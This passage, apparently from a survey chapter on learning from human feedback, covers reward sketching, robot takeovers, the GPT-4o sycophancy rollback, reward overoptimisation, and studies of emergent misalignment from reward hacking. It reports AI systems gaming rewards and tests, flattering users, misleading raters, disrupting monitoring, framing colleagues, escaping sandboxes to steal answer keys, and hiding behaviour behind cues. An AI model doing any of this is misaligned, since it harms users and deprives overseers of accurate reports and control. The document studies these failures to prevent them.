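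The instructions were reasonable, but they allowed errors in the world model to distort the reward model. If an apple faded from the video because of a bad prediction, the sketched reward fell to zero even though a real apple would still have been there. The worker could rate how good the imagined scene was but had no way to mark it as impossible, so her sketch could correct only the reward model, not the world model that had produced the video.

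Rahtz and colleagues suspect that poor predictions caused most of the reward model's mistakes, though inconsistent sketching may also have contributed. The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches. More exploration improved the world model, but the gains levelled off at around 100,000 recordings and some of the blur remained. The researchers concluded that the network's design was probably the main limit, so more data of the same kind would not remove this misspecification.

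A hand-written reward caused another failure. The sketches gave higher scores for being closer to an apple, so the best strategy would have been to stand next to one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a 100-point bonus whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it should when the agent eats an apple. But the agent could also cause this drop by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, and it sometimes did so repeatedly to collect the bonus. The reward model scored each frame separately, so it could not distinguish an eaten apple from one that was out of view. The search for trips to sketch had used the learned reward without the bonus, so it was unlikely to reveal this trick.

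ReQueST would be harder to use for some real tasks. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup would go from safe to broken so quickly that there would be almost nothing in between for anyone to label as dangerous. They also had to choose some settings by running agents in the actual arena, because the reward model's accuracy on held-out sketches poorly predicted the agent's performance. Doing this with a real robot would bring back some of the risk the method is meant to avoid.

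### Learning from takeovers

Much recent work on robots uses a more direct form of correction. A person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and the robot learns from what she does. Like DAgger, this provides new data on the robot's own mistakes, but the person doesn't have to label every situation the robot reaches.

Researchers interpret these takeovers in several ways. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes Sirius as treating takeovers as examples of good actions and as evidence of how far the person trusts the robot. HIL-SERL stores the corrections with both the original demonstrations and the robot's own experience. RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so it can learn that the robot was doing badly even if the person then does no better.

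The quality of the person's movements matters most with complex robots. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch between operator and robot at takeover can make the robot's hand jump and its behaviour get worse afterwards. Its method therefore treats takeovers as a mixture of good and bad examples.

*BEE* (2026) picks out the reliable parts of each correction. It starts with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Someone correcting a robot that is inserting a plug might line it up to the same millimetre each time but vary how fast she pushes. BEE keeps the policy close to the corrections where they are consistent and gives it more freedom where they vary. Across three real tasks and one simulated one, it succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods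 given the same amount of new data. It also needed the fewest interventions on all three real tasks. However, if the corrections share a mistake, this rule will train the robot to repeat it.

Takeovers can also come too late, because many robot policies plan a short burst of movement at once, and the robot may have carried out part of it by the time an operator sees that it is wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator intervenes before the robot carries out the faulty movement. The system pairs the robot's unused plan with what the operator did from the same position over the same length of time, and the robot learns to prefer the operator's version.

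All of these methods need someone to keep watching the robot. *UniIntervene++* gives most of that work to a second learned agent, which decides when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person as backup. The second agent learns alongside the robot's policy, so it could miss some of the same errors, which the person would still have to catch.

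## Language-model reward models and the GPT-4o sycophancy update

A chatbot's developer can't watch every conversation and step in, as a robot's operator can when watching an arm, so it relies on reward models, testers who sample replies, and feedback buttons for users. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too heavily. User feedback contributed to the problem and also helped expose it.

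### The April 2025 update

To update a chatbot, OpenAI has it write replies to prompts, scores them with several reward signals and trains it to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

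OpenAI believes that the changes in the GPT‑4o update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. A thumbs-down usually points to a real fault, but users sometimes favour a reply because it agrees with them. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

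A modest change in how reward signals are weighted can turn a penalty for sycophancy into a reward. Suppose the primary signal deducts 1 point when a reply agrees with a mistaken user, and the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings adds 2. With weights of 80% and 20%, agreeing lowers the reply's score by 0.4 points, but with weights of 60% and 40%, it raises the score by 0.2 points. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs data contributed.

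The checks before launch gave mixed results. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and launched the update.

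The A/B test was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs data as the new reward signal. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a flattering model scores well in both training and the A/B test.

OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model uncritically praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

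When OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, it overrode the model's behaviour on a very large scale, but the reward still needed correcting. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Users' complaints were more useful than their clicks because users could describe the fault in a complaint.

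### A small bias under strong optimisation

A simple model of the fault splits the learned reward for a reply $y$ into two parts:

$$\hat r(y) = q(y) + w\,a(y).$$

Here $q$ is the reply's true quality, $a$ measures a spurious feature such as agreement or length, and $w$ is the weight on that feature learned from the feedback.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a business plan with a fatal flaw. Of the replies it might write, 70% are vague and have a quality of 3 points, 25% explain the flaw and have a quality of 6, and 5% praise the plan and have a quality of 1. The reward model adds 6 points for agreement, so it gives the replies that praise the plan a score of 7.

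The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the chatbot writes $n$ replies and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the reward model scores flattering replies highest, and each reply independently has a 5% chance of being flattering, the user gets a flattering reply with probability $1 - 0.95^n$.

| Replies to choose from | Chance that the user gets flattery | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
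|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.95 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 19% | 5.47 | 4.35 |
| 16 | 56% | 6.55 | 3.19 |
| 64 | 96% | 6.96 | 1.19 |

With four replies, optimisation mostly replaces vague answers with good ones, and quality improves. With 64, it nearly always selects a flattering reply. The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the replies were steadily improving.

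### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on the labels and optimised a policy against each one. They could then score each policy's replies with the original "gold" model.

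They measured optimisation by how far the policy's replies had moved from those of the starting policy, using $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For best-of-$n$ sampling the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to about 5.9 for 1,000 replies and 10 for 60,000. The gold reward followed one curve for best-of-$n$ and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

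The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and falls back to zero when $d$ is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence from its starting point. Penalising this divergence worked no better than stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

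Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of learned reward then adds half a point of true quality on average. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but more optimisation never makes the replies worse. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one that raises the score most where quality is low, as with the flattering replies.

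Overoptimisation occurs even without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the overoptimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for length did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

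Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The reasoning is similar to that for picking the best of many random draws. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies, so the developer can't use the data to identify anything better than the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million only about 4.9. Under this formula, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take a trillion comparisons. If the developer lets $K$ grow faster than $\log M$, the extra optimisation mostly exploits errors in the reward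 model.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They assume that someone chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing which replies are good, so their theory doesn't cover fresh comparisons of the policy's latest mistakes, which Christiano and colleagues found important. They also assume that labels differ from the truth only at random, so the theory doesn't describe raters who share a liking for flattery.

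### When agreement pays

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model more sycophantic. Under weak optimisation, this depends on whether agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most, so a reward model that scores corrections higher on average can still make the language model more sycophantic if a few flattering replies score extremely well.

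To measure how often reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake, the researchers added mistaken beliefs to factual questions, with wording such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-$n$ sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so an average over all prompts could hide both effects.

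Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data comes from users rating replies to their own prompts.

They also derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. Let $k$ measure how strongly training pursues reward rather than staying close to the starting policy. The penalty for agreeing is

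$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{k\hat r}$ over agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the average over the others. In the business-plan example with $k = 1$, training would raise flattery from 5% of replies to 32%. The averages are about 1,097 and 121, so the penalty is 2.2 points. It lowers the score for flattery from 7 to 4.8 and holds its share at 5%.

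The researchers proved this result but did not test the penalty in training. To use the penalty, a developer needs a program that can detect a false belief and a reply that endorses it. Detection is hard because people often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a politely neutral reply can look like mild agreement. A policy trained with the penalty may also learn to agree in ways that the program misses.

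### Taking a bias out of a reward model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured several biases in five reward models, most of them among the best available. To test for length bias, they used school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer nearly three times as long. A reward model without length bias should rank each correct answer above the wrong one equally often.

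An older reward model built on the DeBERTa network favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had overcorrected by training them on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers.

All five reward models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The order of the options also affected the scores in both multiple-choice and free-form tests.

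The researchers' fix changes the reward model's internal calculations without retraining it. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers $h$, from which it calculates the score. To correct length bias, the researchers average $h$ over wordy correct answers and over concise ones, take the difference and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents wordiness. They then remove that direction from every reply:

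$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

This reduced the length and uncertainty biases, and reduced the effect of position in three of the models. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, was 70.1% before the length correction and 69.3% after.

The length correction also held up under best-of-64 sampling. The average correlation between length and reward among replies to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On general prompts, the selected replies scored better on a length-adjusted measure for four of the five reward models. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Choosing among 64 replies is fairly mild optimisation, with a divergence of about 3.2, so these results don't show that the correction would hold up over a long training run.

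Sycophancy was much harder to remove. The researchers kept only questions that each reward model could answer correctly without a user's suggestion, then added one. The table shows how often the reward model scored the user's suggested answer highest.

| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Followed a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
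| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Removing a single direction from the reward model's calculations could not reduce harmful agreement without making something else worse, such as reducing agreement with users who were right. Agreement and correctness overlap in those calculations, probably because users are often right.

Other methods make some progress. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested reward models on wrong answers with added flattery. The paper's own model was often the most accurate, ahead of a standard Bradley-Terry reward model and another debiasing method. The test measured ranking accuracy, which is weak evidence of what replies a policy would arrive at when optimising the reward.

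A reward built from a written list of criteria, each with its own weight, is more transparent. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes such a reward, fitted to preferences that the language model Gemma gave while following Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. Because the criterion was on the list, the researchers could see the error and turn the bonus into a penalty, which made the results less sensitive to users' stated opinions. With an ordinary reward model, they would first have had to suspect the bias and design a test for it. The list also let them require the weight of every undesirable criterion to be zero or negative.

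### Removing one bias and strengthening another

A reward can contain several spurious features, and a policy that can no longer gain reward from one may start exploiting another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how this might happen with length. The researchers trained a small language model with reinforcement learning and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a reply. They ran each version with four random seeds.

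As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Sycophancy and multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the damage.

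Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy had switched from gaining reward through length to gaining it through confidence. This fits the earlier finding that reward models give lower scores to replies that express doubt. At the highest length penalty, dropping a ten-token hedge saves 0.8 points and may also earn a higher score from the reward model. However, shorter replies leave less room for working out an answer, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

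The researchers also retested a published correction that removes the overall relationship between length and reward. It cut the average correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-$n$ sampling compares replies to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models favoured shorter replies on general prompts after the correction. For three of them, this new bias was larger than the original one.

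This can happen when some questions need longer answers. Suppose essays tend to score well and one-line facts tend to score badly. Length and reward will then be correlated overall, even if length doesn't affect the scores of two essays on the same subject. A correction based on the overall correlation will wrongly penalise the longer essay.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. In five of them, true performance fell in at least one setting. For two of those five, the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. One of the two was the direction-removal method, which Lamparth and Fein had helped develop. It still improved results for four of the five reward models.

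The researchers prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of replies, as in the usual benchmarks, can reliably tell a real improvement from a substitution, even if the score uses the true reward. They construct several starting policies for which the same corrected reward model gets identical test scores. Optimising that reward improves one policy and harms another, because the policies go on to produce different replies.

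One recommended check is to optimise a policy against the corrected reward, at least briefly, and then measure its correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B test examined replies from the newly trained model but did not measure sycophancy, so the results still looked good.

### Raters who miss the error

Measuring correctness is difficult when people cannot recognise it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct, and compared their judgements with known answers before and after RLHF. Training raised approval but did not make the outputs more correct. Earlier experiments had used rewards designed to be easy to exploit, whereas this one used standard training.

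Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are correct, both before and after training. At first, raters approve 40 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones. After training, they approve 42 of the correct answers and 25 of the wrong ones. The number of approved answers rises from 55 to 67, but the share of answers that raters judge correctly falls from 75% to 67%.

Limited attention helps explain why raters miss errors. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) lets $\beta$, the reliability parameter of the noisily rational model, vary from one comparison to the next. Suppose a subtle factual error makes one reply 3 points worse than another. A careful rater with a $\beta$ of 1 picks the better reply 95% of the time, while a hurried rater with a $\beta$ of 0.1 picks it only 57% of the time. A reward model that assumes $\beta$ is always 1 will estimate from the hurried rater's choices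 that the replies differ by just 0.3 points, because it cannot distinguish a large difference that is hard to notice from a small one.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose a thousand people compare each pair of three replies, where A is better than B and B is better than C. C's error is easy to spot beside B, but few people notice it beside A because A and C look so similar.

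| Pair | Votes for the better reply | Votes for the worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 525 | 475 |
| A and C | 525 | 475 |
| B and C | 622 | 378 |

A wins 1,050 votes in total and B wins 1,097. When every pair has the same number of votes, a Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by the total votes they win, so it puts B first.

Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. The votes contained cycles that no single set of scores could reproduce and that were too large to be random noise. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but so could groups of voters with different tastes.

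### Help for the raters

One proposal is to give raters an assistant, such as a critique model that points out possible errors in a reply. In Xing's model, the information in each comparison grows with $\beta^2$. If a critique raises a rater's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5, one of her comparisons provides as much information as 25 did before. But a critique that only draws her attention to spelling and layout would leave the important comparisons as uninformative as before. Choosing better pairs to show her is also of little use if she can't see how the replies differ.

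Another approach is to clean the labels afterwards. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of doing this on four preference datasets. The most successful method deleted a label if more than half of six public reward models disagreed with it. Language models trained on the remaining labels had the highest average reward on all four datasets.

Deleting suspect labels worked better than reversing them. On a safety dataset, the average reward was 6.3 with the original labels, 8.5 after deleting those the committee rejected, and 3.2 after reversing them. If the committee is wrong about a label, deleting it loses one correct judgement, while reversing it adds a false one. A single GPT-4o judge was less effective than the committee on every dataset.

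These results came from another reward model's scores, so they might not reveal a bias that the judges share with that model. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were sycophantic to some degree. If a rater correctly prefers a blunt correction to a flattering mistake, a committee of similar models could outvote her and delete her label, removing some of the evidence needed to correct sycophancy.

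Expert review is a partial safeguard, because experts can raise concerns that no test covers. Before the April update launched, only the testers who disliked it raised doubts about it. OpenAI later said it should have paid closer attention to them. It has not said how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless, so it is hard to know how many good updates OpenAI would delay by acting on such doubts.

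## Feedback training after a model has learned to cheat its tests

Feedback can fail to repair a model even if raters judge every reply correctly, because they see only some of what the model does. A company may collect feedback on conversations, then release the same model to write and run code on its own. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, then gave it ordinary safety training on conversations. Its behaviour in conversations recovered, but much of its misbehaviour remained when it worked on its own.

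### How the study worked

Companies often train models to program by giving them tasks, running automatic tests on their code, and rewarding them when the tests pass. The tests are a proxy for a working program, and a model can sometimes make them report success without solving the problem.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's experiment with public models at the UK AI Security Institute, and they outline the original design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic's researchers first taught the model about some exploits, either by describing them in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks that were open to those exploits, rewarding whatever passed the tests. Six evaluations measured its wider behaviour, including whether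 it would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

The researchers deliberately gave the model knowledge of the exploits and the opportunity to use them. They did not reward the wider misbehaviour, which appeared as a side effect. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to others.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, using chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like evaluations, but that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic evaluations, where the model takes a series of actions with tools. For example, a model that had misbehaved on 20% of agentic tasks before the safety training could still misbehave on 14% afterwards.

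### Why more chats would not reveal the problem

Suppose safety training could produce either of two policies. One behaves well everywhere. The other behaves well in chats but misbehaves on 14% of agentic tasks. If all the feedback comes from chats, training minimises

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{chat}}}\big[\ell(\pi, x)\big],$$

where $D_{\text{chat}}$ is the distribution of chat prompts and $\ell$ measures how far the policy's reply to $x$ falls short. The two policies reply identically to every chat, so they have the same loss, and the feedback gives the model no reason to end up with the first.

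Developers usually detect overfitting by testing a model on examples they kept out of training. That doesn't help here if those examples are also chats, because both policies would score perfectly on any number of new chats.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest why a model might end up with the second policy. Training on bad examples can change a model's general tendencies and also teach it tendencies tied to particular cues, such as a code template. Later training on ordinary conversations can reverse the general change while leaving some of the cue-specific tendencies in place. This is a hypothesis, but the researchers' experiments support it.

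### Good behaviour until a cue appears

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. When they asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, it gave almost no misaligned answers. When the system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41%, or about three of the 800 answers per model. The later training had removed nearly all of the misalignment, but a standard test would not have detected what was left.

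The gaps were much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in the same training run. In one dataset, only the recipes for fish dishes contained poison. A model trained on it gave harmless advice to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was on a fishing trip.

| Model and training data | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
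|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | Python format | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Python format | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Teaching materials | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Fishing trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |

The researchers knew which cues to try because they had planted the bad examples. A developer who doesn't know that a dataset contains poisonous fish recipes has little reason to ask the model about fishing trips. The experiments used small-scale supervised training, in which a model copies example answers, so the percentages are not estimates of how often deployed models behave this way.

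A reward can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models on simulated users, half of whom rewarded harmful validation. One model told a validation-seeking user that smoking to stay thin was smart, but it suggested healthier ways to relax when a cautious user's friend had recommended smoking for stress. The feedback in this study was wrong for some users, whereas in Anthropic's study it could be right in every chat and still fail to correct the model's agentic behaviour.

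### Removing the chance to cheat

One remedy is to fix the faulty tests, as with the hand-written rewards discussed earlier. Golechha and colleagues repeated their training with the exploits disabled to see how much difference cheating made. Most models became more likely to disrupt monitoring and frame a colleague when they could cheat than when they could not, although the difference was minimal for the largest model.

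Companies have to find faults in training before they can correct them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, during training in February 2026, the model Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments (the training tasks together with their rewards) and resumed from an earlier version of the model. Returning to that version removed the learned behaviour, but the model could have learned it again if Anthropic had not changed the environments.

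In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and checked them all. It flagged more than 10% for faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Automated monitors had found some faulty environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

### More varied feedback

Another remedy is to give feedback on the kinds of task where the misbehaviour remains. If a model misbehaves on 14% of agentic tasks and 1,000 of 10,000 feedback examples are agentic, about 140 will show the misbehaviour, whereas none will if all 10,000 are chats. The developer still has to include the right kinds of agentic task, since a model could learn to behave well in an office simulation and keep cheating on code.

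Eshuijs and colleagues list more diverse safety training among the successful remedies in Anthropic's study, but do not say how much it helped. Related evidence comes from Anthropic's later assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The researchers found that adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify carrying on. They measured this on an evaluation kept out of training, so the improvement extended beyond the training tasks.

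### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, changes how the training prompt describes the exploit. The developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable on this task, then leaves out that statement when using the model. The model still learns to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that the model learned from its original training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the permission weakens this association.

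Dubiński and colleagues report that this technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's experiments, so a rate of 20% would fall to between 2% and 5%. Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. However, misalignment persisted, especially on agentic evaluations, when researchers instead added the permission to recorded attempts afterwards and trained the model to copy them.

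An instruction that permits a behavior during training can itself become a cue for that behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers matching Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those answers. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs, but restoring the instruction in those nine models brought it back almost 100% of the time. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought it back. A differently worded training prompt worked better, and the persona returned only with prompts very close to it.

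Two features of Anthropic's method may explain why it did better. Its model learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning. In tests where models learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, Dubiński and colleagues examined both features:

| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers when the training prompt returned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own answers | 11.6% |
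| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Answers written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Answers written with reasoning, which the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The same answers with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Most of DeepSeek's improvement came before the training data included the reasoning itself, so the format or content of the answers may also matter. Training on a model's own answers did not help every model, and the researchers did not test reinforcement learning.

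Later work found similar weaknesses. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in place of an ordinary description, but every related cue the researchers tested increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the word often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's internal activity resembled its activity on the training prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did, which could help developers choose prompts to test.

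### What the replication found

Golechha and colleagues trained four public models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the exploits, all four learned to cheat in most runs, even though the same prompt told them not to. When synthetic documents described the exploits instead, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. One Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of tests but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% and 5.5% of questions in two other evaluations. Its average across all six evaluations was 12.8%, mostly because of the colleague test. In two models, the synthetic documents increased misalignment before any practice on programming tasks, an effect Anthropic had not found. Some of the later misbehaviour may therefore have come from the documents.

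Inoculation also had less clear effects in the replication. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on one model, which learned to cheat with all of them. The model disrupted monitoring and framed a colleague most often with inoculation prompts. The researchers did not give it safety training after the programming tasks, so the replication doesn't test Anthropic's finding that such training worked better in chats.

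Eshuijs and colleagues criticise the original study for using a closed model and reporting few training details, which makes it hard to reproduce or apply to other models. In their own experiments, larger models exploited vulnerable users less when playing a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in two other settings (0.81 and 0.72). Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would exploit these users.

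### From experiments to deployed models

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up closer to the scale of a commercial model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's real environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It had never made such attacks before this training. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward.

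The researchers deliberately chose faulty environments and left out the usual protections. Anthropic ran the same security simulations on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as much. The experiment shows that cheating during training can cause misbehavior that ordinary tests may miss, but it doesn't show how common the problem is among released models.

Anthropic initially suspected that faulty training environments had contributed to the real security incidents, but its later assessment did not identify a single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more frequent over time, so the environments did not seem to reward it directly. Anthropic also acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. In a simulation of the most serious incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took severely harmful action about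 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

### Automated search for repairs

Some researchers now use AI agents to search for better safety training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and some attempts to bypass safeguards. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten faults, including reward hacking and deception. The same work appears on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

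For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small public model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training. The agents saw only their scores, never the test questions, and could see one another's results. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

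A model that improved from 60% to 80% on a benchmark would close half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero. The geometric mean therefore rewards repairs that work in several settings. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

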